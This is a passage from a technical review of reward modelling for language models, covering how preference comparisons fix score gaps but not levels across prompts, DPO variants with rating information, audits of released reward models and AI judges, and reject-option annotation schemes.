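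Grade prediction is the more relevant test for gap sizes. The model predicted the exact grade for 30% of 448 held-out pairs and came within one grade for 73%. Reward models trained with the older losses were exact for at most 16% and within one grade for at most 49%, even after Afsharrad and colleagues fitted thresholds to the models' scores.

Those baselines are suspiciously weak, though. In HelpSteer2-Preference, about 22% of pairs were ties and another 33% were slight preferences. If the held-out pairs had a similar mix, a model that always answered "equal" would be exactly right on 22% of them and within one grade on 55%, which is better than every baseline. The new method also beats this constant guess, so it has learned something about gap sizes, but its lead over the older losses may be exaggerated.

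*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) uses labels that record which of two preferences is stronger, for example that A beats B by more than C beats D. The score gap between C and D then serves as a lower bound on the gap between A and B. This also restores the sizes of gaps but not levels. If the two pairs came from different prompts, however, the labels would compare gaps across prompts, which is information that Whitfill and Slocum's theorem shows is missing from ordinary comparisons.

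### Predicting a distribution over quality levels

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model that gives a probability to each rating from 1 to 9. It reads these from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits, and the final score is their weighted average. The probability that the chosen response beats the rejected one is

Σᵢ p_chosen(i) · [p_rejected(1) + … + p_rejected(i − 1)]

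and training on comparisons makes this as large as possible.

The comparisons don't fix the level of the output, even though it looks like a rating. If the model is certain that the chosen response deserves a 2 and the rejected one a 1, the formula gives 1, just as it does for a 9 and an 8. Prompts A and B could therefore get the same scores, or scores in the wrong order, without increasing the loss.

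An optional second method uses extra labels to restore the level. Annotators mark each response as good, normal or bad, and training pushes its probability into ratings 7 to 9 for good, 4 to 6 for normal and 1 to 3 for bad. Both responses to prompt A would end up near the top of the scale and both responses to prompt B near the bottom, while the comparison would still determine the order inside each range. The labels are coarse, and for general data an AI judge produced them, with light manual correction. Not every pair needs them, so a developer can label a small part of the data and train on the rest as ordinary comparisons.

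Experts picked 100 clearly good and 100 clearly bad responses to test the result. A 32-billion-parameter model trained without quality labels already tended to score the good ones above 5 and the bad ones below 5. The comparisons can't have taught it this directly, so the tendency probably came from what the language model had already learned about ratings. Training with the labels moved scores for the good responses into the 7-to-9 range and scores for the bad ones into the 1-to-3 range. This was an easy test because it left out mediocre responses, where a threshold is most likely to fail.

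Calibration also improved when the model sorted responses into the three levels. Expected calibration error, the average difference between a model's confidence and how often it is right, fell from 10.6% to 5.2%.

On standard benchmarks, which mostly test choices within a prompt, training with the same labels changed the 32-billion-parameter model's average from 74.2 to 73.9. But in a role-playing test with finer manual labels, it raised the share of the model's top choices that were not bad responses from 56.1% to 59.3%.

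### What a bad winner does to a language model

Many developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly with DPO. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(βΔ), where

Δ = log[π(y_chosen | x) / π_ref(y_chosen | x)] − log[π(y_rejected | x) / π_ref(y_rejected | x)]

As before, π is the model being trained and π_ref is the reference model. The loss falls when the chosen response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one.

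After conversion, DPO treats prompts A and B the same way. It pushes down the probability of a response rated 3 at A and pushes up the probability of a response rated 1 at B. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this kind of training makes sense only if one response is good and the other poor. If both are good, the model should imitate both, and if both are bad, it should avoid both.

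How much harm this does depends on where the probability goes, which the loss does not determine. Suppose that at prompt B the reference model gives 10% to the chosen response, rated 1, 10% to the rejected response, rated 0, and 80% to good responses that nobody rated. All three outcomes below make the chosen response four times as probable as the rejected one, so they have the same loss.

| Outcome | Chosen, rated 1 | Rejected, rated 0 | Good responses |
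|---|---|---|---|
| Probability moves from rejected to chosen | 16% | 4% | 80% |
| The chosen response crowds out good ones | 40% | 10% | 50% |
| Both rated responses fall | 4% | 1% | 95% |

*Filtered Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) focuses mainly on the second outcome. It argues that a poor chosen response does more damage than a good rejected one. A model that becomes less likely to give one good answer usually has many others left, but making a poor answer more likely takes probability away from other answers, since probabilities sum to one. The paper proposes filtering out poor chosen responses during training.

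In practice, DPO often produces something closer to the third outcome. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) find in *Rethinking DPO* that rejected responses dominate the loss, so training often fails to make chosen responses more probable. Rejected responses dominate because the loss depends on the ratio of the chosen and rejected responses' probabilities, and the same absolute change moves that ratio more when applied to the smaller probability. If the chosen response is ten times as probable as the rejected one, the loss is ten times as sensitive to the rejected one's probability.

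The third outcome is harmless at prompt B if the probability goes to good responses. It would be bad at prompt A, because both of the responses that become less likely are good. Viano and colleagues also cite several studies in which this kind of training favoured responses unlike any in the data.

The quality of the chosen responses seems to matter. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) replaced the chosen responses in UltraFeedback's comparisons with better ones and trained again. A second round of replacements raised the reward of the model's outputs further, on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of prompt. Better chosen responses also widen the gap with the rejected ones, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen responses' quality. A reward model picked the replacements, so the higher reward may also partly reflect that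 model's biases.

### Putting the ratings back into DPO

Most attempts to improve DPO with ratings use the size of the rating gap, usually by subtracting a margin or offset m based on that gap, which gives the loss −log σ(βΔ − m). At the start of training, the model is identical to the reference, so Δ is 0 for every pair. Ordinary DPO therefore gives every pair an initial weight of σ(0), or 50%, whatever its ratings. With an offset, the initial weight is σ(m), which is 73% for m = 1 and 95% for m = 3. Pairs with larger offsets also contribute to training for longer.

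*Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024) sets m to the logarithm of the difference in scores. Its clearest success was making a small language model less toxic. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, the offset version cut toxicity almost in half, while ordinary DPO hardly reduced it. With 10,000 pairs, ordinary DPO did nearly as well as the offset version.

The results were weaker for summaries of Reddit posts, where people had rated quality on a seven-point scale. GPT-4 compared the two methods' summaries on 100 posts at each of five levels of randomness, and preferred the offset version in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases. With 100 posts, the standard error is 5 points, so only the 62% is more than two standard errors from an even split. One reason may be that the offset depends on the logarithm of the difference in ratings, which is 0 for pairs one point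 apart, so the method treats those pairs exactly as ordinary DPO does.

Wang and colleagues found even smaller differences with a 70-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference.

| Training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.1 | 55.7 |
| Ordinary DPO | 40.4 | 52.8 |
| DPO with a margin | 41.1 | 52.6 |
| DPO weighted by preference strength | 41.0 | 52.9 |
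| REINFORCE with the best reward model | 57.6 | 85.0 |

Both benchmarks use an AI judge to compare a model's answers with another model's. The three DPO versions are within a point of each other, which is less than the margin of error. REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning algorithm, did far better by scoring new responses as the model wrote them. For this model and dataset, the training method mattered much more than whether DPO was given the gap sizes.

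Viano and colleagues report better results for smaller models. They tested one method with an offset proportional to the rating gap and another with an added squared-error term that pulls βΔ towards the gap. Averaged over three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, these methods had the highest win rates against the starting models, ahead of ordinary DPO and several methods that use only ratings or only comparisons.

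Their theory suggests that rating gaps should help most when rewards span a wide range. The known error bounds for learning from comparisons alone grow exponentially with that range, for much the same reason that people's choices can't distinguish a large gap from a very large one. Accurate rating gaps remove this exponential growth, and the guarantee still holds when the ratings contain some error.

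A simpler option is to discard pairs whose ratings are too close. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) tested five minimum gaps, and the length-adjusted win rate stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%. A minimum gap of three points gave the best result, but differences this small could easily come from variation between training runs. A higher minimum also leaves fewer pairs and changes which models the chosen responses come from, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the gap.

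None of these methods solves the problem Viano and colleagues begin with, because prompts A and B have the same gap. A developer who has kept the ratings could instead drop every pair whose winner scored below 2, which would remove prompt B and keep prompt A. *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs* (2024) proposes a method that also uses the poor responses. The language model receives a target score along with the prompt and learns what responses with that score look like. It would learn A's second response as an example of a 3 and B's first response as an example of a 1, so it wouldn't have to unlearn the good response or imitate the bad one. After training, the developer asks for the highest score.

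The training therefore depends on the level of the ratings, including any errors in that level. If a lenient rater gave B's better response a 3, the model would learn from it as an example of the same quality as A's second response.

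## Audits of released reward models and AI judges

A developer who downloads a reward model, or uses a general-purpose language model as a judge, doesn't control how it learned to score. If a model was trained only on comparisons, its scores for each prompt could in theory have any overall level, so the developer has to test whether that level means anything. Researchers who have run such tests find that the levels contain information about quality, mixed with large differences between prompts that don't appear in human ratings.

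### Two meanings of "calibrated"

Papers on reward models use "calibrated" in two senses. A *calibrated score* represents the same quality on every prompt, so any two responses that score 3 are equally good. A *calibrated preference probability* matches how often people prefer one response to another. If a model predicts 73% for a thousand pairs, people should choose the predicted winner in about 730 of them.

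A Bradley–Terry model can have calibrated preference probabilities without calibrated scores. Suppose the better response to prompt A is excellent, the worse response to prompt B is useless, and people choose the better response 73% of the time on both prompts. A model that scores A's responses 4 and 3 and B's responses 6 and 5 predicts this rate correctly, because both gaps are 1, but it scores the useless response above the excellent one.

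A regression model can have the opposite problem. It might reproduce A's ratings of 4 and 3 exactly, while people choose the better response 95% of the time instead of 73%. This is easy to repair. The developer collects some preferences and fits the two numbers a and b in

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(a · [r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)] + b)

which is known as Platt scaling. With a = 2.9 and b = 0, a gap of 1 gives 95%. Preferences between responses to the same prompt can't repair a Bradley–Terry model's levels in this way.

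Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of calibration in *WildReward*, using a reward model that learned from chatbot users' reactions. To test its preference probabilities, they fitted a and b on half of a set of response pairs and measured the expected calibration error on the other half. The error was 2.8% for WildReward and 8.8% for ArmoRM, an older reward model. WildReward never trained on pairs, so a model can learn good preference probabilities from absolute labels. But the test compares responses to the same prompt, so adding any offset to either model's scores would not have changed the result.

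### Subtracting each prompt's typical score

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested whether levels are useful by removing them. They took 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated responses each and generated twelve more responses to every prompt with two small language models. A reward model scored all sixteen. For each prompt, they then subtracted the average score of the generated responses from the score of each rated one, which they call *reference centering*. This shifts all four scores equally, so their order stays the same. They selected the 30% of rated responses with the highest scores (454 responses), once with centering and once without, and compared the average human ratings of the two sets.

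Centering made the selection worse for all six reward models in the main test. If a model's levels were unrelated to quality, centering should have helped by removing noise from the selection.

| Reward model | Trained on | Average rating, original scores | Change after centering | Share of selection replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Comparisons | 3.27 | −0.33 | 50% |
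| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | Comparisons | 3.24 | −0.26 | 50% |
| Tulu-3-8B-RM | Comparisons | 3.20 | −0.15 | 38% |
| URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | Ratings | 3.28 | −0.15 | 31% |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | Ratings | 3.33 | −0.13 | 28% |
| DPA-Mistral-7B | Ratings | 3.31 | −0.07 | 23% |

A random selection would have averaged 2.83. The first Skywork model therefore lost about three quarters of its advantage over chance, even though its ranking of the responses to each prompt had not changed. The levels of its scores contained useful information that its training loss did not require.

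The three models trained on comparisons lost at least as much from centering as the three trained on ratings, but this doesn't mean that their levels were more accurate. Centering also causes a larger loss when levels vary widely relative to the gaps within prompts, because it then replaces more of the selection.

The loss shows only that the original levels were better than none, not that they were right. Centering would hurt even a perfect scorer. In the running example, subtracting each prompt's average from the true ratings gives A's two responses scores of 0.5 and −0.5, and B's two the same. The top two are then a 4 and a 1 instead of a 4 and a 3.

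Rater leniency might explain the results on HelpSteer, since a reward model could in principle learn which prompts went to generous raters. It can't explain the results on IFEval, where a program checks whether each response obeys instructions such as a word limit. For all six models, centering lowered the pass rate of selected responses by 6 to 11 percentage points. On half of the 541 prompts, the six candidate responses either all passed or all failed, so only the level could help with those prompts. Losses were smaller in a test on news summaries, where centering reduced coverage of key content for five models, clearly for four of them, and made almost no difference for ArmoRM.

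AI judges behaved like the reward models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 each rated the HelpSteer responses ten times, and centering made the selections based on their average ratings worse by 0.10 points for Sonnet and 0.22 for Haiku.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tried subtracting only part of each prompt's typical score. They tested fractions in steps of a tenth, chose the best one on half of the prompts, and applied it to the other half. The best fraction was zero in 11 of 12 cases and one tenth in the other.

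These models also have the most room to improve on levels. If a developer kept a model's order within each prompt but chose perfectly how many responses to take from each, the average rating of the selection would rise by 0.36 to 0.48 points. Correcting the order within prompts as well would add only about 0.04 to 0.06 more. The figure for levels is too optimistic, because a perfect choice requires knowing every rating in advance, including the rater's random errors. Still, the difference is so large that better ordering within prompts would probably improve pooled selection only a little.

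### How a model could learn levels from comparisons

A reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, and this could explain where the useful levels come from. In the usual design, the final layer multiplies a list of features φ(x, y), which the network computes from the prompt and the response, by a list of weights w:

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

The Bradley–Terry loss then depends only on

w · [φ(x, y₁) − φ(x, y₂)]

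Suppose one feature counts factual errors. A's two responses have 0 and 1 errors, and B's have 3 and 4. In both pairs, the response with fewer errors wins, so training gives errors a negative weight, say −1. The scores are then 0 and −1 for A, and −3 and −4 for B. The model ranks A's responses above B's, as the ratings do, although no comparison included a response from each.

Suppose another feature records whether the prompt is about programming. It has the same value for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels out of the loss, and any weight on it fits the data equally well. If B is a programming prompt and the weight is 5, B's scores become 2 and 1, and both of its bad responses score higher than both of A's good ones.

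Comparisons therefore determine the weights of features that differ between responses to the same prompt, but not those of features that differ only between prompts. This division is less exact in real networks because they learn the features and weights together and start from a trained language model. But the example shows how a model's levels can be partly informative and partly arbitrary.

Even a feature with a well-determined weight can mislead. If longer answers tend to win, the model may learn to reward length, and then score every essay above every correct one-word answer. Rewarding length would work for comparing answers to the same prompt, but not for comparing answers to different prompts.

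Several of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's checks fit this account. In one, they paired each response with its own prompt and with four random wrong ones. For the six models, the response scored highest with its own prompt 88% to 99% of the time, against 20% by chance. The Bradley–Terry loss never compares the same response under two different prompts, but the models probably learn to penalise irrelevance in general because irrelevant answers usually lose within a pair.

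They also gave every prompt the same polite, empty reply. If the level were an amount the model adds for a certain kind of prompt, this reply's score should rise and fall with the average score of the real responses. The correlation was between −0.30 and 0.40, so most of the level seems to come from the responses or from how well they fit the prompt.

The models' scores agree with human ratings partly because they reflect how well a response fits its prompt. Across HelpSteer prompts, the models' average scores correlated with the average human ratings at 0.40 to 0.58. Replacing the real prompt with a fixed instruction such as "Please respond." lowered the correlation to between −0.03 and 0.15.

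Some of the original correlation comes only from averaging the model's scores and the human ratings over the same four responses. A model's scores for two of the responses still correlated at 0.22 to 0.31 with human ratings of the other two, a comparison that avoids this overlap. Human ratings of the first two correlated with human ratings of the other two at only 0.38, so the models predicted fairly well how good other responses to a prompt would be.

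Training on comparisons doesn't guarantee useful score levels, however. All eighteen released scorers gave a HelpSteer response a higher score if raters liked the other responses to the same prompt, even after adjusting for the response's own rating. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's own 1.7-billion-parameter regression models showed the same pattern, but their Bradley–Terry models of that size, trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, did not. The released models that learned from comparisons may have useful levels because they are larger or were trained on more varied data.

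### Differences between prompts that raters don't share

One reason to distrust the levels of the models' scores is that much of their variation lies between prompts, unlike that of human ratings. On HelpSteer2, the between-prompt share of variation was about zero for human helpfulness ratings, 0.34 to 0.64 for the six reward models (the Tulu model was highest), and 0.46 and 0.50 for the two Claude judges.

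On HelpSteer, all eighteen scorers had shares between 0.45 and 0.65, compared with 0.26 for people. Noise explains part of this gap, because only one person rated each response and random errors lower the human share. Correcting for noise raises the human share to between 0.32 and 0.55, depending on the assumed reliability of the raters. Noise can't explain the gap on HelpSteer2, where the human share stays near zero after the same correction, although a contrast effect between paired responses may have lowered it.

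The type of training loss seems to matter. Among the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs, the average share on HelpSteer2 was 0.33 after regression and 0.54 after Bradley–Terry training. On HelpSteer, the averages were 0.45 and 0.71, respectively. For released models, which differ in many other ways, the ranges for the two kinds of training overlap.

A high share doesn't prove that the levels are bad, because a change such as squaring a set of positive scores can alter the share without changing which responses a developer would select. Levels are more worrying when they follow something that raters ignore. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski split the single-turn HelpSteer2 prompts into a longer and a shorter half. All seventeen scorers they tested gave lower average scores to the responses in the longer half, by 0.02 to 0.39 standard deviations. The human ratings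 differed by only 0.05, which could be due to chance. Response length explained from 4% of the variation between prompts for one Skywork model to about a third for ArmoRM and DPA.

Such offsets can distort a ranking of language models that answered different questions. In one test, five language models each received one of four sets of prompts at random, and a reward model ranked them by average score. Across twenty random assignments, the ranking differed from the one based on all prompts between 0 and 12 times, depending on the reward model. Centering did not clearly fix this, so developers should give every language model the same prompts where possible.

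Removing the levels ought to help most on HelpSteer2, but the evidence there is mixed. Subtracting the average score of each prompt's two responses raised the correlation with human ratings across the whole pool for five of seven reward models, though by no more than 0.03. For some models, it also roughly halved the share of selected responses that were the worse of their pair. Yet the average rating of the top 30% didn't rise for any model and fell by up to 0.24.

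### Thresholds and the type of training

For five of the six reward models, the thresholds that kept 30% of HelpSteer responses kept 46% to 60% of HelpSteer2 responses, perhaps because HelpSteer2's responses are better. The average rating of the kept responses is a more useful check. It was between 3.19 and 3.39 on HelpSteer2, almost the same as the 3.17 to 3.38 on the prompts used to set the thresholds, so on average the thresholds did roughly what a developer would want.

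They did worse at keeping out bad responses. The share of kept responses rated below 2 rose from 0.4–3.1% to 3.4–8.5%. A company that uses a threshold to decide which answers its customers see would care much more about that increase than about a stable average. Some of the increase could come from differences between the two datasets' raters and instructions, which the test can't separate from errors in the reward models.

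HelpSteer2-Preference (Wang et al.) advises developers to use absolute thresholds only with regression models, whose scores correspond to descriptions such as "mostly helpful". It recommends Bradley–Terry models only for relative filtering, such as keeping the best of ten responses to the same prompt, because a Bradley–Terry score is meaningful only in comparison with the scores of other responses to that prompt.

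The scores from their own best Bradley–Terry model range from −33.5 to 2.65. This odd range is a smaller problem than the differences in offset between prompts, which would remain even if a developer mapped the scores onto a scale from 0 to 4.

The audit supports the advice only partly. With their original scores, the models trained on ratings selected slightly better responses from the HelpSteer pool, at 3.28 to 3.33 against 3.20 to 3.27. But ArmoRM and DPA had HelpSteer ratings in their training data, which probably helped them. On HelpSteer2, the only threshold that still kept about 30% was for a Skywork model trained on comparisons, while those for the three models trained on ratings kept 54% to 60%. A developer should check any threshold against some human ratings of responses to the kind of prompts it will be used on, and should be especially careful with a Bradley–Terry model, because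 its training does not fix the levels of its scores.

### Benchmarks for comparing across prompts

WildReward is an attempt to train a model whose scores are comparable across prompts. Peng and colleagues started with WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used a language model to classify each user's follow-up message by the satisfaction it expressed with the previous response, from outright rejection (1) to explicit satisfaction (4). This gave 186,000 labelled responses, with no pairs.

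The model learns to answer three yes-or-no questions about each response, namely whether the user's satisfaction y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. Its score is

r = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

With probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, the score is 2.6. Each label applies to a single response, so adding an arbitrary offset to the scores would increase the loss, as in regression. Unlike regression, the method doesn't assume equal steps between levels.

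Peng and colleagues tested the scores across prompts on 948 responses from conversations held out of training, each labelled positive or negative. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a random positive response scores higher than a random negative one. Most such pairs come from different conversations, so offsets affect the result. WildReward had a significantly higher AUC than several established reward models, most of which were trained mainly on comparisons.

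This test favoured WildReward, because the labels came from the same collection of conversations and almost the same labelling process as its training data. The labels also measure users' reactions, which aren't quite the same as quality. A relevant follow-up question counts as positive, and a demanding user acts like a severe rater. In a more independent test by Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, on the HelpSteer pool, WildReward's selection had an average human rating of 3.24, about the same as those of the models trained on comparisons, and centering lowered that average by 0.17. So WildReward's advantage across prompts may not extend far beyond the kind of label it was trained on.

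*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a set of 102 prompts, called Ties, that each have several equally good answers. "Name a color of the rainbow", for example, has seven. A reward model earns credit if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and further credit if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. A developer could easily mistake this for a test of calibrated scores.

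Suppose "red", "green" and "blue" score 5.0, 4.8 and 4.5, and "brown" scores 2.0. The correct answers are within 0.5 of each other and at least 2.5 ahead of the wrong one, so the model passes. Adding 100 to all four scores would not change the result. Ties therefore measures the relative size of gaps within a prompt, which ordinary accuracy ignores, but not the scores' absolute levels. Malik and colleagues describe it as a test of whether a model is well calibrated between equally valid answers, which differs from both senses of calibration above.

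Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that reward models with larger between-prompt shares tended to score lower on Ties, with a correlation of −0.61 over fourteen models. Offsets can't have lowered the Ties scores directly. Small gaps between good and bad answers might explain the correlation, because they would raise the between-prompt share and make Ties harder to pass. The estimate is very uncertain, with an interval from −0.96 to −0.02, and several of the models belong to the same family.

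The other five parts of RewardBench 2 ask a model to pick the best of four responses to one prompt, so offsets don't affect them either. This design is reasonable for a benchmark meant to predict best-of-n performance. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between the overall score and performance when each model picked the best of 16 responses. The design is less useful for choosing a filter. Of the nine scorers in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's study, the one with the highest accuracy on the original RewardBench selected HelpSteer responses with an average rating 0.04 to 0.09 points lower than those selected by the best scorer.

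### A judge that knows the prompt but not the response

A scorer can also fail in the opposite way, by getting the overall level of scores fairly right but choosing poorly among responses to the same prompt. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5 rate four responses to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. Across all responses, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores, which many developers would consider good enough. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average from both sets of scores, the correlation was only 0.27.

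To see what this means for best-of-4, Landesberg calculated the *recovery*:

recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of the best picks − quality of random picks)

The judge recovered 21% of the possible gain. It picked the best response 32% of the time, against 25% by chance.

The variance figures show how the overall correlation could look so much better. About 74% of the variation in the judge's scores and 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. The overall correlation is a weighted sum of the correlations between and within prompts:

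0.47 ≈ √(0.74 × 0.81) × 0.53 + √(0.26 × 0.19) × 0.27

These figures imply a correlation of 0.53 between the prompts' averages. The first product is 0.41 and the second is 0.06, so the judge's ability to tell apart responses to the same prompt contributed little to the overall correlation. Replacing each of the judge's scores with its average for that prompt would raise the overall correlation slightly, to about 0.48, but the judge could no longer choose between responses to the same prompt.

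Adding easy cases makes the overall correlation even more misleading. When Landesberg included deliberately bad responses, the correlation rose to 0.82, although the judge was no better at choosing between similar responses. Five other judges, tested on 500 prompts, also had higher correlations overall than within prompts. But the best of them recovered 69% of the possible gain, so the weakness isn't inevitable.

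Tied scores caused much of the problem. The judge used only about 20 different values, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg therefore ran a separate test on 7,000 pairs, in which the same judge compared responses directly. Ties fell from 60% to 4%, and recovery, measured here for best-of-2, rose from 21% to 61%. The judge's scores were tied in 3,662 pairs whose reference scores differed, and the direct comparison agreed with the reference in more than three quarters of them. About 500 pairs had an obvious winner, so both recovery figures are somewhat too high.

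Direct comparison isn't always better than scoring. Comparing every pair of four responses takes six judgments, while scoring each response takes four. In a stricter best-of-4 test that accounted for the number of tokens used, comparisons did worse than scores for both judges Landesberg tried.

Recalibrating the scores with a rising curve raised five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because a rising curve can't reverse the order of two responses. A developer could easily mistake the higher correlation for a sign that the judge had improved.

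### When to remove an offset and when to predict it

For reinforcement learning, removing the offset is right. It doesn't affect the best achievable model, but it adds noise to training. Wang and colleagues removed it in their REINFORCE runs by generating four responses to each prompt and subtracting from each reward the average of the other three:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + r₄ − rᵢ) / 3

The algorithm subtracts from each reward the average of the other three, so rewards of 6, 5, 5 and 4 become 1.33, 0, 0 and −1.33. Adding 100 to all four rewards would not change these results. The algorithm then makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, instead of reinforcing all four. With the same reward model, a model trained this way scored 85.0 on Arena Hard, against 58.6 for one trained with PPO, which uses a second network to estimate the typical reward. Wang and colleagues suspect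 that errors in that network explain the difference, though they didn't test this separately.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski describe a related method from *Removing Prompt-Template Bias in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The method learns an offset for each prompt template and subtracts it before training the language model. Its success in training is no reason to use it for filtering, because in training each response is compared only with other responses to the same prompt, while in filtering it is compared with the whole pool.

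A developer who wants to filter but distrusts the levels can let human ratings decide how much weight they deserve. With μ for the average score of some generated responses to the prompt, the predicted rating is

a + b_W · (r − μ) + b_B · μ

where b_W is the weight of a response's lead over the generated ones and b_B is the weight of the level. Setting b_B to zero gives full centering, and equal weights preserve the original ranking. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski fitted the weights on half of the HelpSteer prompts and tested them on the other half, the average rating of the selection changed by between −0.01 and +0.02. The original scores already gave the levels about the right weight for this purpose, despite their large between-prompt shares. On data where offsets are less informative, the same fit could show that they deserve less.

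Predicting the typical score helps route prompts to one of several language models. According to Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026) estimates each prompt's mean reward from a numerical representation of its text. An offset raises every language model's expected reward at a prompt by the same amount, so the router still picks the same model. The router can also determine whether an expensive model's expected improvement is worth the price, if a point of reward is worth the same at every prompt.

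The offset matters again if the router has to recognise prompts that no available model can answer well. A low predicted reward could mean that the responses will be bad, or only that the reward model gives low scores to that kind of prompt. Better prediction doesn't solve this, since even a perfect prediction would include the offset. The developer would need human judgments of whether the responses to such prompts are good enough.

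## Annotation schemes that put absolute information back

Adding a button to the comparison form takes the least labour of any way to collect human judgments of whether responses are good enough. Other schemes take more labour and restore different information, such as how responses to different prompts compare or how much better one response is than another.

### A button for rejecting everything

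A *reject option*, which economists call an outside option, lets the annotator say that none of the responses is acceptable. Rho (2025), in *A Contextual Quality Reward Model for Reliable and Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, uses it to give a reward model's scores a zero point that separates acceptable responses from unacceptable ones.

Suppose an annotator sees several responses to prompt x. Each response has a value u(x, y), and rejecting them all has a value C(x), which is the standard that a response to this prompt must meet. Each value gets some independent random noise, and the annotator picks the option with the highest total. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a bell-shaped curve with a longer tail on the right), the probability of picking an option is proportional to the exponential of its value:

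P(choose yⱼ) = exp(u(x, yⱼ)) / [exp(C(x)) + Σ exp(u(x, yₖ))]

where the sum runs over all the responses shown. Now write R(x, y) = u(x, y) − C(x) and divide the top and bottom by exp(C(x)):

P(choose yⱼ) = exp(R(x, yⱼ)) / [1 + Σ exp(R(x, yₖ))]

P(reject all) = 1 / [1 + Σ exp(R(x, yₖ))]

The denominators are the same, so dividing the first probability by the second and taking the logarithm gives

R(x, yⱼ) = log[P(choose yⱼ) / P(reject all)]

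The score is the log-odds of choosing the response over rejecting every response. A positive score means the response is above the annotators' standard, so it counts as acceptable under Rho. When annotators choose a response, the odds of choosing one over another still depend only on the difference in their scores, as in the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose the standard for prompts A and B is a rating of 2, and a rating point is worth one unit of R.

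| Prompt | Ratings | Scores | Choose the better | Choose the worse | Reject both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 and 3 | 2 and 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| B | 1 and 0 | −1 and −2 | 24% | 9% | 67% |

The better response beats the worse one by the same odds on both prompts, so only the rejections, not the ordinary comparisons, distinguish A from B. Adding 5 to B's scores would now increase the training loss, because the model would predict that annotators reject both responses only 1% of the time.

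However, zero marks a separate standard for each prompt. Rho expects annotators to be stricter about factual questions than about creative writing. Suppose a medical answer must deserve a 3.5 to be acceptable and a poem only a 1. A medical answer that deserves a 3 then scores −0.5, and a poem that deserves a 2 scores 1. These scores suit a developer deciding whether to show each response to a user. But pooled selection would keep the poem before the medical answer, although the medical answer has the higher rating. The score still differs from quality by a prompt offset, −C(x), which rejections determine but don't remove.

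The option to reject every response also brings back rater offsets. A severe annotator rejects more often, which lowers the scores of all the responses that annotator saw. Severity cancels when an annotator chooses between two responses, but it affects whether the annotator rejects everything, just as it would affect ratings on a two-point scale.

It also loses some information about order. An annotator who rejects both of B's responses doesn't record that one was better, and an annotator who chooses A's first response doesn't record that the second was also acceptable.

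Another weakness of Rho's model is that it treats the noise in each response's value as independent. Suppose annotators reject a certain response half of the time when they see it alone, so that its score is 0. If they see two identical copies, they should still reject both half of the time, but the model would predict that they do so only a third of the time. To fit the data, it would have to score each copy −0.69 when there are two and −1.39 when there are four. The zero point would then depend on how many similar responses the annotators saw.

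Rho considers the assumption tolerable for a fixed prompt, but some evidence suggests that it fails for closely related language models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1.8 million votes and found that votes between versions of one model were 1.37 times as decisive as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. When AI judges chose among three answers, a near-copy took votes mostly from the answer it resembled, although this was less clear within a single prompt.

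### The film review experiment

A zero point is especially useful for best-of-n, because generating more responses gives the reward model more chances to make a mistake. If each unacceptable response has a 5% chance of getting a positive score, the best of 32 such responses will have a positive score 81% of the time.

Rho tested this with film reviews. A small language model continued the openings of real reviews, and a sentiment classifier scored each continuation from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), with anything above 0 counting as acceptable. Rho simulated human annotators' choices by adding Gumbel noise to the scores of two continuations and to a score of 0 for rejecting both, then trained a reward model on 10,000 of these choices.

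With ordinary best-of-n, the number of false acceptances, where the reward model gave the winning response a positive score but the classifier gave it a negative one, rose from 104 at n = 1 to 210 at n = 32. The average true score also rose, so a developer watching only the average would have missed the problem.

Rho's remedy is to generate the responses in batches and stop once the best one so far passes a threshold. The threshold rises with the number of responses. Let F(t) be the fraction of responses to hard prompts that score t or less, where a hard prompt is one on which the language model rarely produces an acceptable response. The threshold τₙ for n responses satisfies

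F(τₙ)ⁿ = F(0)

For example, suppose 2% of the responses to hard prompts score above 0. The best of 32 would then score above 0 about 48% of the time. The formula raises the threshold until about one response in 1,600 passes, so that the best of 32 passes 2% of the time. In the experiment, the threshold was 0.60 after 16 responses and 0.75 after 32.

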